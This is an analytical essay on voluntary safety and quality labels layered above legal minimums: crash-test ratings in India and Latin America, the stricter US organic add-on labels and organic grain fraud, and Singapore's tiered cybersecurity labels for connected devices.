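European and American raters test cars that must already meet a legal crash standard. Latin NCAP published its first star ratings in 2010, and Global NCAP, a British charity, published its first Indian ratings in 2014. Both worked in markets where governments required much less. A car that got no stars there might also have failed the legal minimum in Europe.

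### What the law required

In February 2014 the Indian government told parliament that India had no mandatory full-vehicle crash standards and required only one crash test for small cars. It said stricter standards needed test laboratories, which India was still building (Lok Sabha, *SAFETY STANDARDS FOR SMALL CARS*, 2014). In Latin America, carmakers still treated airbags as optional. By November 2011 Argentina and Brazil had passed laws to make them compulsory by 2014 (Latin NCAP, 2011).

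The usual benchmark is a United Nations regulation under which 40% of the car's front hits a deformable barrier at 56 km/h. Governments adopted this test, or a national version of it, at very different times. The Latin American dates below come from *The potential for vehicle safety standards to prevent deaths and injuries* (Wallbank, Kent and colleagues, 2019), and the Indian dates come from Global NCAP's *SAFERCARSFORINDIA TIMELINE*.

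| Country | Frontal test, new models | Frontal test, all new cars | Side test, all new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2012 | 2014 | None |
| Argentina | 2014 | 2016 | 2022 |
| Chile | No separate date | 2016 | 2016 |
| India | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Mexico | 2019 (planned) | 2020 (planned) | 2020 (planned) |

Weak rules let carmakers sell the same model at different levels of safety. The Peugeot 208 earned four stars from Latin NCAP in 2014, but its basic version lacked the side airbags and electronic stability control that the basic European version had (Latin NCAP, 2014). Latin NCAP's head, Alejandro Furas, said that the same models cost less in Europe and came with more equipment, according to Global NCAP's *Peugeot And Fiat Make Progress On Safety But Chevy Disappoints*. Buyers could not see some of the differences. In 2017 an Indian Renault Duster with a driver's airbag earned three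 stars, while the same model had earned four in Latin America, where Renault fitted a larger airbag.

Wallbank and colleagues suggest that such differences arise from which markets a production line supplies. If a line supplies two regions, its cars may satisfy the rules of both, but if it supplies only a country with weak rules, its cars need to meet only those rules.

### The first results

Latin NCAP's first round, in October 2010, covered nine cars, according to Euro NCAP's *Latin NCAP joining worldwide NCAP consumer testing for automotive safety* (2010). These were six models, three of them tested both with and without airbags. ANCAP (2011), the Australasian rating programme, reported scores from zero stars for the Geely CK to four for the Toyota Corolla. With airbags, the Fiat Palio and Volkswagen Gol rose from one star to three, but the Peugeot 207 only from one to two.

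By late 2011 Latin NCAP had tested seven of the region's ten bestselling cars, and one-star cars still dominated the market. Latin NCAP buys the most basic version of a popular model from a dealer and crashes it at 64 km/h, which involves about 31% more energy than the UN test. Choosing the basic version lowers the scores, but it lets the buyers with the least money see how the version they can afford performs.

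Global NCAP also chose entry-level versions for its first Indian tests. The Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, Tata Nano, Hyundai i10, Ford Figo and Volkswagen Polo all got zero stars for protecting adults. Together they made up about a fifth of new-car sales in India. The bodies of the Alto, Nano and i10 collapsed so badly that airbags would not have helped much. The Figo and Polo kept their shape, so airbags could have protected the people inside.

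Indian carmakers objected that 64 km/h was too fast for a fair test. But Global NCAP had also assessed the cars against the UN standard at 56 km/h, and its *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe* reports that four of the five failed. The Figo passed only because the dummy's head narrowly missed the steering wheel.

Critics also questioned Global NCAP's motives. *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test*, a 2016 Business Standard article by Modi, noted that Global NCAP had partnerships with airbag makers, including one with about 40% of the world market, and that India imported all its airbags. Global NCAP replied to similar criticism that parts makers had never funded its crash tests and that its money came mainly from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the FIA Foundation, a motoring charity. The partnerships are a fair reason for suspicion, but they can't explain why three car bodies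 collapsed.

### From zero stars to redesign or withdrawal

Volkswagen responded fastest, withdrawing the version of the Polo without airbags from sale in India as the results came out. A version with two airbags earned four stars. The change was fairly easy because the Polo's body was already sound.

Nissan's Datsun Go, launched in 2014, got zero stars from Global NCAP that November. Global NCAP's David Ward said its body was "so weak that it is pointless to fit an airbag", according to IIHS's *Global NCAP tests show how cars sold in India fall short*. Global NCAP wrote to Nissan's chief executive asking him to withdraw the car. In March 2015, after meetings with Global NCAP, Nissan agreed to use better steel and fit front airbags. India's crash standards would not apply to existing models for another four and a half years, so the bad publicity probably explains the timing. But the government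 had already announced that standards were coming, so Nissan gave up less by agreeing to the redesign.

Nissan took longer to respond in Mexico. Latin NCAP gave its Tsuru, a version of the 1992 Sentra, zero stars in 2013. As of October 2016, the car was still Mexico's seventh-biggest seller that year, according to Fortune (2016). That month, Global NCAP, Latin NCAP and IIHS arranged to crash a Tsuru into a Nissan Versa from the US market. Nissan built both cars in Mexico. On the eve of the crash, Nissan announced that it would stop producing the Tsuru in May 2017, according to Global NCAP's *Nissan Finally Take Zero Star Tsuru Out Of Production Following NCAP Campaign*. The test indicated that the Tsuru's driver would probably have died.

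Furas credited the campaign with ending the Tsuru. The Truth About Cars' *The Nissan Tsuru (aka 1992 Sentra) is Dead* (2016) pointed to Mexico's new safety law, which the old design could not meet. Both explanations are plausible. The law made it pointless to invest in the Tsuru, but the required crash tests were not due to cover existing models until 2020, so Nissan could have kept selling the car until then. Campaigners also said that Tsurus had been involved in more than 4,000 deaths between 2007 and 2012. Nissan had sold 2.4 million Tsurus, so the death toll alone does not show how dangerous the car was compared with others.

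*Impact Assessment of Latin NCAP on the safety performance of cars*, a master's thesis by Rojas Morales (2020), describes how the Chevrolet Aveo improved in stages. In 2015 the car had no airbags and an unstable body, and scored zero points for adult protection. By 2017 it had two airbags and a stable body, but it still got zero stars because Latin NCAP had made its tests harder in 2016. A new Aveo, built in China instead of Mexico, earned two stars in 2018 and three in 2019. Its crash scores were the same in both years, and the only change among the features Rojas Morales lists was a seat-belt reminder for the driver.

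Many cars built in India for export already met the UN standards, which made it harder for carmakers to claim they couldn't meet them. But exports don't seem to have driven any of these changes.

### How buyers reacted

Bad ratings did little damage to sales in India. Two years after the first tests, Modi found that sales of the Figo and Nano had grown and Alto sales were flat. Sales of the i10 had moved to a newer Hyundai, and the Polo's decline followed Volkswagen's emissions scandal. An industry analyst told him that ratings might matter for exports and in some cities but had "no impact in the mass market". Some buyers in Latin America may not have known about the ratings. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, found that some leading dealers did not tell customers about Latin NCAP's ratings, or quoted European ones instead.

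Good ratings may have helped sales more. Toyota made airbags standard on all its Indian cars in late 2014 and later reported a 19% rise in sales. By October 2022, India's top five cars with five stars had sold over 900,000 units. Dalvi (2022), in *India's top five Global NCAP five-star-rated cars sell over 900,000 units*, called a strong rating a "sales catalyst". But neither figure is compared with sales of similar cars without the airbags or the stars, so other features could explain the sales.

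### India's crash law

When Global NCAP published its second round of crash-test results in November 2014, the top civil servant in the road transport ministry called them "a wake-up call to industry" and promised a government rating programme. The industry's trade association called the results scaremongering. A month later, a minister told parliament that frontal and side crash tests would become compulsory once the laboratories were ready.

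Other events added to the pressure. A cabinet minister, Gopinath Munde, died in a car crash in Delhi in June 2014. In August 2015 a court order temporarily stopped the sale in Assam of cars that failed crash tests. The government issued its rule that year, and the tests became compulsory for new models in October 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Front airbags for both driver and passenger became compulsory in 2021.

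Carmakers then began competing on safety beyond the legal minimum. In December 2018, when the law covered new models but not yet older ones, the Tata Nexon became the first car to earn five stars in Global NCAP's Indian tests. In January 2022 the transport minister approved a draft rule requiring six airbags, but postponed it that September and dropped it a year later.

### Bharat NCAP

The government's own programme, Bharat NCAP, began on 1 October 2023, two weeks after the minister abandoned the six-airbag rule. Participation is voluntary. According to *All SUVs tested by Bharat NCAP so far* (Kukreja, 2024), it had tested four vehicles by June 2024. By March 2026 it had tested 35 models. *Every car crash tested by Bharat NCAP so far* (Singh) lists 37 rated cars on sale in November 2026, 35 with five stars and two with four.

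Nearly all these cars have at least six airbags as standard, though the law requires only two. A voluntary tier should raise safety above the legal minimum in this way, but this one covers only the models that makers choose to enter. The government may nominate a car for testing, yet NDTV's *Bharat NCAP Retested 7 Cars Before Revealing Results* reports that makers entered all 35 models tested by March 2026. Global NCAP had embarrassed makers by picking basic versions of bestselling cars. Singh's list includes neither the Alto nor the Renault Kwid, a small car that got zero stars in three consecutive tests in 2016. Millennium Post argues that makers submit their strongest cars and leave weaker ones untested. An unrated car is therefore hard to judge, as is a helmet without the Snell mark.

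The stars are also a coarse measure of differences between the rated cars. The Citroen Aircross earned five stars with 27.05 points out of 32 for adult protection, and the Tata Harrier EV earned five with a perfect 32. The Maruti Baleno got four stars with 26.52 points. Buyers can compare the points, but the ministry does not disclose the penalties for faults such as an unstable body.

Seven of the 35 models were retested before Bharat NCAP published their results. Its rules allow this when data are incomplete or when a maker finds a problem and proposes a fix. Retests can make cars safer before customers buy them, but they also hide which makers needed a second attempt.

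### Measuring the effect on cars and deaths

In a thesis, Rojas Morales examined Latin NCAP's results from 2010 to 2019. The average number of airbags per tested car rose from 1.1 to 3.9, and the average frontal-impact score rose from about 7 to 11.2 out of 16. Rojas Morales credits Latin NCAP with a positive effect, but the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison. Over the same period, Brazil, Argentina and Chile made airbags compulsory, and safety equipment became cheaper.

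The sample also changed, because carmakers sponsored more of the tests in some years than in others. Sponsored cars scored about 48% better for adult protection than the rest, so some of the apparent progress could come from carmakers submitting better cars. Body stability did not improve steadily. About 87% of the cars tested in 2017 had stable bodies, compared with only about 52% in 2019.

Rojas Morales found no study linking Latin NCAP's ratings to injuries in the region. The published figures for lives saved come from models of what better equipment or laws would do, and they don't isolate the effect of ratings. For instance, Wallbank and colleagues estimated that crash regulations in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico would save about 11,000 car occupants by 2030. Bloomberg Philanthropies, one of Global NCAP's main funders, commissioned that study. According to the Inter-American Development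 Bank, a separate model in *The Lancet Global Health* implies that better vehicle design could prevent about 33,000 deaths a year in the region, or 28%.

### Substitute for law, or preparation for it

Crash-test ratings led Volkswagen, Toyota and Nissan to improve cars in India, or promise to, years before the law required it. But the Renault Kwid, launched in 2015 after two rounds of bad publicity for other makers, got zero stars. In Latin America, the Chevrolet cars tested averaged zero stars for adult protection three years in a row, up to 2017. Where bad ratings hardly affected sales, as in India, makers who could tolerate the criticism had little reason to change.

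Ratings also seem to have helped bring about India's law by giving officials public proof that popular cars failed a test other countries required. The government was already building laboratories and aligning its rules with the UN's, so the ratings probably made the law come sooner or made it harder for industry to resist.

In Latin America, progress on car-safety law depended heavily on national politics. Latin NCAP published ratings for the whole region, but Brazil set a frontal crash standard for new models from 2012, while Mexico had still not applied its own by early 2019. The ratings cannot have prompted Brazil's airbag law, which passed in March 2009, about a year and a half before Latin NCAP published its first results.

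The abandoned six-airbag rule is the best evidence for the opposite effect, in which a voluntary scheme replaces a stricter law. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not prove that the rule was dropped because of Bharat NCAP.

### The cheapest cars

Voluntary improvements tend to reach cheap cars last. In Europe, makers first fitted electronic stability control to luxury cars, and in many countries they voluntarily fitted it to few of the smallest cars. Wallbank and colleagues therefore assumed that voluntary fitting in Latin America would level off at 60% of new cars after 20 years. Optional equipment creates a similar divide within a single model. The basic Duster that Global NCAP tested in 2017 had no airbag and got zero stars. The version with an airbag got three stars, but buyers who could afford only the basic one did not get that protection.

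A law covers these buyers but may raise the price of their cars. In December 2013, weeks before Brazil was due to require airbags and anti-lock brakes in all new cars, the finance minister said he might delay the rule because it could add over $600 to the price of basic models (Claims Journal, 2013). The rule still took effect in 2014. Latin NCAP had estimated that an airbag cost under $50 to produce, though a safer car may also need a stronger body and better brakes.

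Maruti Suzuki's chairman argued in 2014 that adding safety features would make India's roads less safe. This could happen if higher prices kept enough families on motorcycles. In an invented example, the yearly risk of death per 100,000 people is 10 in a basic car, 7 in a safer one and 40 on a motorcycle. If a law makes every car safer but 5 in 100 buyers stay on motorcycles, the average risk falls from 10 to 8.65, but if 10 in 100 do, it rises to 10.3. A voluntary rating avoids this danger by leaving the basic car on sale, but the people who buy that car don't get the added protection.

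## Organic food and the stricter labels added to it

Organic law in the United States applies only to products described as "organic", whereas every car and helmet on sale must meet a legal standard. A farmer may spray a field with any permitted herbicide and sell the crop, as long as it isn't labelled organic. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026), the term may appear only on farm products that comply with its organic regulations or with a programme it accepts as equivalent.

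Organic certification is a voluntary tier above the rules for ordinary food. Two newer American labels, Regenerative Organic Certified and the Real Organic Project, add their own requirements to it. They rely on organic certification for much of the rest of their standards, so fraud or a loophole in it can affect their products too.

### The organic rules

The federal organic regulations, issued under a 1990 law, took effect in 2002. They prohibit most synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, along with genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge. Switching a field to organic takes three years.

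USDA leaves most inspections to certifiers that it accredits, about 80 businesses and state governments according to AgNet West, a farm news service. A certifier inspects each farm every year and must approve a product's label before it goes on the packet. The farm or food company pays the certifier, which could tempt the certifier to be lenient. The main safeguard is USDA's power to withdraw accreditation. Farms that sell less than $5,000 of organic goods a year may use the word "organic" without a certificate if they follow the rules, but they may not use the official seal.

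USDA's *About Organic Labeling* describes four grades of claim, which depend on the share of organic ingredients, leaving out water and salt:

- "100 percent organic": every ingredient is organic, and the packet may carry the USDA seal.
- "Organic": at least 95% of the ingredients are organic, and the packet may carry the seal.
- "Made with organic" oats, for example: at least 70% are organic. The front may name up to three ingredients but may not carry the seal.
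- Below 70%, the maker may identify organic ingredients only in the small print.

These grades show how much of a product is organic, but not how far the farm went beyond the minimum standard. A tomato grown in a carefully tended field and one grown without soil in a greenhouse can both be labeled "100 percent organic".

Before 2002, private certifiers had their own organic standards, some stricter than others. Federal rules now forbid them to require anything stricter than the regulations as a condition of using their marks. This spared shoppers from comparing dozens of definitions of organic, but any stricter label had to come from someone other than the certifiers.

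### Soil-less crops and confined animals

Two disputes led farmers to create such labels. One was over hydroponics, in which plants grow in a nutrient solution or in an inert material watered with one. Supporters say it saves water and supplies fresh produce all year. Opponents say organic farming means building healthy soil, so a crop grown without soil can't be organic. In 2017 the board that advises USDA on organic standards voted 8 to 7 to keep soil-less crops eligible for organic certification, a vote that NCAT's *Takeaways from the Real Organic Symposium* calls "bitterly-contested".

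The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, and five farms from the Real Organic Project then sued USDA for letting hydroponic produce carry the organic seal. They cited a passage in the 1990 law that requires organic growers to maintain soil fertility. USDA replied that the passage applies only to growers who use soil. A federal court accepted this in 2021 and an appeals court agreed in 2022, so hydroponic produce can still carry the seal.

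The other dispute was over large livestock operations. Organic cattle must graze for at least 120 days a year and get at least 30% of their feed from pasture during the grazing season, and all organic animals must have outdoor access. For years some egg producers met the outdoor rule with a roofed porch attached to the henhouse. USDA issued a rule in January 2017 to end this practice and set minimum space for each bird, but a new administration withdrew it in March 2018 before it took effect.

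USDA's *Organic Livestock and Poultry Standards (OLPS) Final Rule*, the successor to that rule, came in November 2023 and covers indoor and outdoor space for poultry, as well as health care, transport and slaughter. Most of its requirements have applied since 2 January 2025, but USDA's timetable gives egg and chicken farms that were already certified by then until 2 January 2029 to provide the required outdoor space, soil and vegetation. A shopper who buys organic eggs in December 2026 therefore still cannot assume that the hens had the space that USDA first tried to require almost ten years earlier.

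Jeff Moyer, then head of the Rodale Institute, an organic research organisation, had a more general criticism of the federal programme. *“Beyond Organic” Food Labels Seek to Supplant the USDA Standard* (O'Reilly, 2018) quotes him describing its message to farmers as "Once you cross this line, you're in the club." A farm that met the standard gained nothing more from the label by improving further, and the standard itself was hard to change.

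### Regenerative Organic Certified

The Rodale Institute, the clothing company Patagonia and the soap maker Dr. Bronner's launched Regenerative Organic Certified in March 2018, days before USDA withdrew the animal-welfare rule. The label adds requirements for soil health, animal welfare and the treatment of farmers and workers. The Rodale Institute notes that the federal standard omits labour conditions. The label also excludes soilless growing and large confined livestock operations.

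The Regenerative Organic Alliance's label has three levels. A farm must commit at least 10% of its operation for bronze, 50% for silver and 100% for gold, according to *The New Frontier of Regenerative Agriculture Certifications* (Vulin, Condra and colleagues, 2024). The Alliance's *From Soil to Shelf* (2026) says that each level represents more thorough practice and that everyone starts at bronze. The low requirement for bronze attracts farms that could not afford the top level, as in Fischer and Lyon's model of labels with several tiers. But a bronze farm may keep most of its land outside the scheme, and shoppers are unlikely to guess this from the word "certified".

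Auditors visit every year, and farms must have a laboratory test their soil every three years. But the results do not affect whether a farm keeps its certificate, according to Climate Collaborative's *Regenerative Agriculture Certscape* (2025), which compares six regenerative labels using their own descriptions. One reason is that a drought can spoil a careful farmer's results. The label therefore certifies that a farm uses methods that should improve soil, without requiring evidence that the soil has improved. The alliance's director told Pfoutz (*Regenerative Organic Certification*, 2022) that it cut its soil indicators from eight to five after a pilot because it did not want testing to be too expensive or daunting for farmers.

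Pfoutz reports that brands pay about twice as much as farms for certification. Some buyers cover more of the cost. Frontier Co-op, which sells spices, signs three-year contracts so that farmers know they can recover the cost of switching, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Regenerative Organic Certified emerges as one of food’s fastest-growing labels* (2026). This removes much of the risk that a farmer will pay for a higher standard and then find no customers.

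### The Real Organic Project

Dave Chapman, a Vermont farmer, co-founded the Real Organic Project in early 2018, after the vote on hydroponics. Its standards (Real Organic Project, 2024) require crops to grow in the ground, in soil connected to the subsoil and bedrock. Cattle must get at least 40% of their feed from pasture over the grazing season, with a goal of 50%. A dairy herd may not exceed 1,000 animal units per milking facility, although exceptions are possible where the climate favours grazing. A unit is 1,000 pounds of animal, so the limit is about 700 cows weighing 1,400 pounds each.

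The project judges the whole farm. A business with any hydroponic or confined production can't get the label even for its best field.

The project's soil rules are almost identical to USDA's. It says the only difference is that it honours "the legal meaning of the word 'must'". Its complaint is about enforcement, because the federal text already requires growers to maintain or improve their soil. For crops grown in soil, the label can therefore be useful without stricter written rules, just as a helmet mark can be useful if it only confirms that a helmet meets the legal minimum.

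Real Organic Project charges farmers nothing for certification. Donations from shoppers, farmers and private foundations cover the costs, according to its *Why Get Certified?*. The project therefore loses no fees when it refuses a farm, but it has to keep raising money. Its inspectors return only every five years, so a farm that began confining its animals a year after a visit might keep the label for another four years unless the yearly federal inspection or a neighbour's complaint exposed it. The federal inspector would be checking for breaches of the federal rules, and confining the animals might not break them.

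| | USDA organic | Regenerative Organic Certified | Real Organic Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil-less crops | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Feed from pasture for grazing animals | At least 30% | Grass-fed or pasture-raised | At least 40% |
| Working conditions | Not covered | Fair pay and safe conditions | Interviews with employees |
| Inspection | Every year | Every year | First visit, then every five years |
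| Who pays | Farms and food companies | Farms and brands | Donors |

### How much of organic farming they cover

Americans spent $76.6 billion on organic products in 2025, and organic food made up 6.1% of the food market, according to NCAT's *Organic Market Report Shows Strong Growth* (2026). The Organic Trade Association's *California* (2025) counts over 28,400 certified organic operations in the country, including farms, processors and traders.

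The Real Organic Project has certified about 1,100 farms (Real Organic Project's *Who We Are*), equal to about 4% of those operations. It reported 300,500 acres in 2024, equal to about 6% of the roughly 4.8 million acres of organic farmland in the United States, although a few of its farms are Canadian. In 2022 it had just over 800 farms. Marchetti and Burcham noted that year in *Labels 101*, written for the organic watchdog Cornucopia, that products with either of the new labels were not widely available in grocery shops.

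Regenerative Organic Certified looks far larger. By 2025, 344 brands had licences, and the label covered 438 farms, 60,920 smallholders and 19.9 million acres. That acreage is about 8% of organic farmland worldwide and four times all the organic land in the United States, so most of it must be abroad. The label had covered only 237,404 acres in November 2022, which means its acreage grew 84-fold while the number of farms grew less than fivefold. A few very large holdings, probably grazing land, must account for most of the increase, so the number of farms or brands is a better guide to how widely the label has spread.

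The supply of organic farms limits both labels, and a label that requires organic certification first can't recruit farms that give it up. *U.S. Organic Farm Sales Reach $14.3B Even as Acreage Shrinks 2%* (Good, 2026) reports that US farm sales of organic goods rose 28% between 2021 and 2025, to $14.34 billion, but the number of operations rose only 3% and the land fell 2%. Certifiers told researchers that 40 to 50% of the farms that gave up certification had stopped farming organically and 30% had gone out of business, while only 11% blamed cost or paperwork (Acres U.S.A.).

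### Europe's older associations

In Europe, private labels preceded the first European rules on organic crops, which came in 1991. Demeter, the mark of biodynamic farming, dates from 1928, and the German associations Bioland and Naturland followed in 1971 and 1982. After 1991 the associations kept their own marks and made European certification a minimum requirement for using them. About half of Germany's organic farms belong to one of these associations, a far larger share than either American label has reached among American organic farms.

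The three associations' standards are stricter than the European rules in ways that a shopper can understand. The European rules let a farmer run part of a farm conventionally under certain conditions, while the associations require the whole farm to be organic. Bioland allows 140 laying hens per hectare, compared with 230 under the European rules. Demeter forbids farmers to remove cows' horns and requires them to treat their fields with herbal and manure preparations. There is little scientific evidence that the preparations work, so not every extra requirement makes the food or the farm better.

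Large retailers have helped to sustain the stricter labels. In 2018 the discount chain Lidl agreed to sell Bioland products in Germany and began moving its own organic brand to the Bioland standard. This gave farmers a much bigger buyer than the specialist shops. It also raised fears that a discounter would push prices down until the extra work was no longer profitable, so Bioland negotiated rules on fair dealing to prevent that.

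The European minimum did not weaken alongside these labels. Since 2022 the rules have stated that organic crops must grow in living soil connected to the subsoil and bedrock, with a temporary exception for some existing greenhouse beds in Nordic countries. The Real Organic Project uses nearly the same words. Governments and other farm groups shaped the European rules along with the associations, whose members could evidently have a higher standard without abandoning the public one.

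### What shoppers know and pay

In *Product Labelling in the Market for Organic Food*, Janssen and Hamm (2012) surveyed 2,441 buyers of organic food in six European countries, asking them to choose between products with different organic logos and prices. The amount buyers were willing to pay varied considerably by logo. But they often judged the strictness of each scheme subjectively, with little knowledge of its rules. A familiar logo might therefore earn more than a stricter one that few people recognise, which is a problem for any new label.

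The choices in such studies are usually hypothetical, and people may be more generous when they aren't spending their own money. Records of actual purchases avoid this problem. In a USDA report, Carlson and Jaenicke (2016) used household purchase records to compare organic and conventional prices for 17 foods. In 2010 organic spinach cost 7% more and organic eggs 82% more. These premiums are for the basic organic label, and it is impossible to tell from prices alone how much of each is due to the label rather than to other differences between the products.

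Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) placed either a Fair Trade label or a meaningless one on the same two coffees in 26 American shops. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. When the researchers raised the price of the more expensive coffee by 8%, its sales held steady, but a 9% rise in the price of the cheaper one cut its sales by 30%. Many shoppers liked the label, but those who bought the cheaper coffee would not pay much extra for it.

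No comparable experiment seems to exist for the two American add-on labels. According to sales data, the number of people buying USDA organic products rose 6.6% in 2025, while the number buying Regenerative Organic Certified products rose 22%, from a much smaller base. Some people in the second group may have bought a favourite brand that had just added the logo. The head of one certified brand, Philosopher Foods, told FoodNavigator-USA that its products offer three times the nutrients for double the price. Buyers persuaded by that claim are paying for nutrition, which the label does not certify.

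### The grain fraud

Nobody can tell organic corn from ordinary corn by looking at it, and laboratory tests catch only some cheating, so buyers depend on records of where the grain came from. From 2010 to 2017, Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, passed off ordinary grain as organic. He held organic certification for some fields, but over 90% of the more than $142 million of grain he sold was not organic. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. Most of the grain became animal feed, so farmers who used it unknowingly sold non-organic meat and eggs as organic. In 2019 a court sentenced him to just over ten years in prison.

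Imports had the same weakness. In 2017 *The Washington Post* traced 36 million pounds of soybeans shipped from Ukraine through Turkey to California. They left Ukraine as an ordinary crop and arrived with organic papers, which added about $4 million to their value.

Organic certification uses outside inspectors, unlike the self-certification of helmets, but these frauds still got through. An inspector who visits a genuine organic field may find nothing wrong, because the fraud shows up only when someone compares harvests with sales. A farm with 500 organic acres that yield 130 bushels each can supply 65,000 bushels. If the farmer sold 200,000 bushels as organic, an inspector could detect the fraud, but only with all the sales records.

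USDA's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule requires such comparisons. ProFood World's *USDA Publishes Strengthening Organic Enforcement Final Rule* describes it as tighter oversight of production, handling and sale. Since March 2024, inspectors have had to check quantities and trace products back to their source at yearly inspections. Most brokers and traders now need certificates too, every organic import needs an electronic one, and certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their clients each year. The rule addresses the methods used in both cases, but it can't detect a farmer who secretly sprays a certified field and reports a believable harvest.

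The fraud also hurt honest farmers by pushing down the price of organic grain. The Real Organic Project (2024) still lists fraudulent imported feed among its complaints. Its own label only partly protects against this, because a poultry farm may meet every pasture rule and still buy its grain from a dishonest dealer.

### Regenerative without organic

No law defines "regenerative" the way federal law defines "organic". Broadly, the word refers to farming that restores soil and wildlife. Whole Foods Market's description covers soil, biodiversity and carbon capture but doesn't mention organic methods (FoodNavigator's *5 CPG brands fueling the regenerative agriculture surge* (2026)). A Greener World's regenerative certificate does not require farms to meet the organic standard, while Demeter's American branch requires farms to meet that standard but not to be certified organic.

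Food labelled "regenerative" may have been grown with synthetic herbicides, though a shopper could easily suppose the label is stricter than organic. Some schemes also don't tie the claim closely to the food. According to Climate Collaborative, the Soil & Climate Initiative lets brands that can't trace their ingredients to a farm pay from $15 an acre per year to support farms in transition, with the option of a claim on the packet. The money may do real good, but the food in the packet may come from other farms.

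There is still a good case for these labels. Only about 1% of American farmland is organic, and a conventional farmer who plants cover crops and halves herbicide use improves much more land than an organic farmer who moves from silver to gold. A label open only to organic farms would offer the conventional farmer nothing. The problem is that the labels share a word, so a first step and a top standard look alike in a shop.

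The size of the problem depends on the measure. Ecovia Intelligence's *Regenerative Agriculture Standards and Challenges* estimates that certified regenerative land grew from under 1 million to about 25 million acres between 2021 and 2025. Regenerative Organic Certified covers about 80% of that land. But Regenagri, a British scheme, covers more than 332,000 farms, over five times as many as Regenerative Organic Certified, and the food companies Cargill and ADM run their own programmes on another 7.5 million acres (FnB News (2026)). Crawford (2026), in *What's holding organic back?*, lists rival claims such as regenerative, and questions about the value and integrity of organic certification, among the obstacles to the organic industry's growth.

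Even labels that require organic certification add to the number of labels on food. A farmer and inspector who spoke anonymously to O'Reilly in 2018 complained of "clutter and confusion" and of fees and records that big companies could handle more easily than small farms. The Real Organic Project charges nothing and asks for no extra documents with its application, which addresses the complaint about fees and records, but it can do little about the clutter.

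### Reform from outside or from within

Some organic farmers fear that stricter private labels will weaken the USDA standard. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when quality falls, the customers who care most are often the first to leave, and that they would also have complained most effectively. If the strictest farmers and their customers put their effort into a private label, USDA will hear less from them and more from the large producers who are content with the present rules. The label's promoters also have to explain why shoppers need it. The Real Organic Project tells shoppers that American organic food "is losing its way", which may lower the value of the USDA seal for thousands of careful farms without the extra label.

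So far the project's supporters have kept pressing USDA. Its boards include more than 20 current or former members of the department's advisory board, and its farms sued the department after the label was created. The project also says that its newsletter provoked a public outcry over growers who sprayed herbicide just before installing hydroponic systems, and that USDA then changed its policy after ordinary lobbying had failed. That is the project's own account, but it describes a plausible advantage of having a label, since a group with 1,100 farms and a mailing list can embarrass a regulator in a way that farmers acting separately can't.

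Because both schemes require USDA organic certification first, their farmers still depend on the USDA seal and lose money if it loses credibility. A rival label that let farms drop the federal certificate would give them much less reason to defend the seal.

The add-on labels' record on federal policy since 2018 is mixed. USDA revived the animal-welfare rule and tightened enforcement against fraud, but at most part of the credit belongs to the labels, because organic trade groups had also campaigned and sued over animal welfare, and the fraud cases had alarmed the whole industry. The federal rule on hydroponics, the issue that led to the Real Organic Project, has not changed. Soil-less produce still carries the same organic seal as produce grown in soil, though shoppers can avoid it by buying produce with the project's label where that label is available.

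## Cybersecurity labels in Singapore, Britain and the United States

Singapore, Britain and the United States have each created a voluntary security certificate. Singapore and the United States label products, while Britain certifies organisations. Security is difficult to certify because it can change after testing. A security camera may be running different software a month after a laboratory tested it, and even if the software stays the same, attackers may find a flaw that the laboratory did not know to look for.

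### Singapore's four levels

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. Connected household devices can earn one to four asterisks, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. In outline, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers* describes them, the levels are:

- Level 1: the product meets basic requirements, such as a unique default password for each device and a supply of software updates.
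- Level 2: it meets all the mandatory requirements of international standards.
- Level 3: the maker designed it with security in mind, and an approved laboratory has analysed its software.
- Level 4: an approved laboratory has also tried to break into it.

At Levels 1 and 2, the maker declares that the product complies and sends the agency supporting documents. Outside laboratories test the product only at Levels 3 and 4. The asterisks on the label look like equal steps, and a shopper is unlikely to know that laboratory testing starts at the third.

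The levels have also changed. The Straits Times' *Four levels of rating* (2020), a guide from the launch, describes Level 2 as a check that the maker had built security into the design. That check is now part of Level 3, so old and new labels with two asterisks mean different things, as do old and new car ratings. Expiry limits the confusion, because under the launch rules a label stayed valid only while the maker supplied security updates, and for three years at most.

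Singapore made Level 1 compulsory only for home routers. A voluntary label is a poor remedy for insecure routers because the flaws often don't harm their owners. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of routers, cameras and other devices, mostly by trying common factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to knock websites offline. The devices usually kept working, so their owners had little reason to pay for more secure ones.

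### How many makers went above Level 1

The first four labelled products, from three local brands, were all rated Level 1, the lowest level, according to The Straits Times' *3 Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label* (2020). By July 2022 the agency had issued 176 labels. The Atlantic Council (2022), an American think tank, counted 148 at Level 1, 16 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 4, which leaves two at Level 3. This means 16% of the labels were above Level 1.

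Many of the labelled products were routers, for which Level 1 was compulsory, so much of the early growth may have come from the law rather than demand from shoppers. Of the 12 products tested in a laboratory, ten had reached the top level. Perhaps makers already paying for laboratory tests find the last step worth the extra cost, or only makers with very secure products apply.

MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry, reports that the scheme had labelled 870 products by mid-February 2026, almost five times as many as in 2022. The ministry says Level 1 is no longer enough for routers because it does not adequately cover weak encryption, weak authentication and insecure storage, which attackers now exploit. Singapore will therefore require routers to meet Level 2 by the end of 2027, as CAICT's *Singapore*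 (2026) notes.

The new rule would achieve little if most routers already had Level 2, so the government evidently did not expect makers to reach that level voluntarily. A Level 2 router will soon only meet the legal minimum, and its maker will have to pay for laboratory tests to stand out again. But the existing label gave the government a stricter standard that makers already knew how to meet, so it could raise the legal minimum without writing a new standard.

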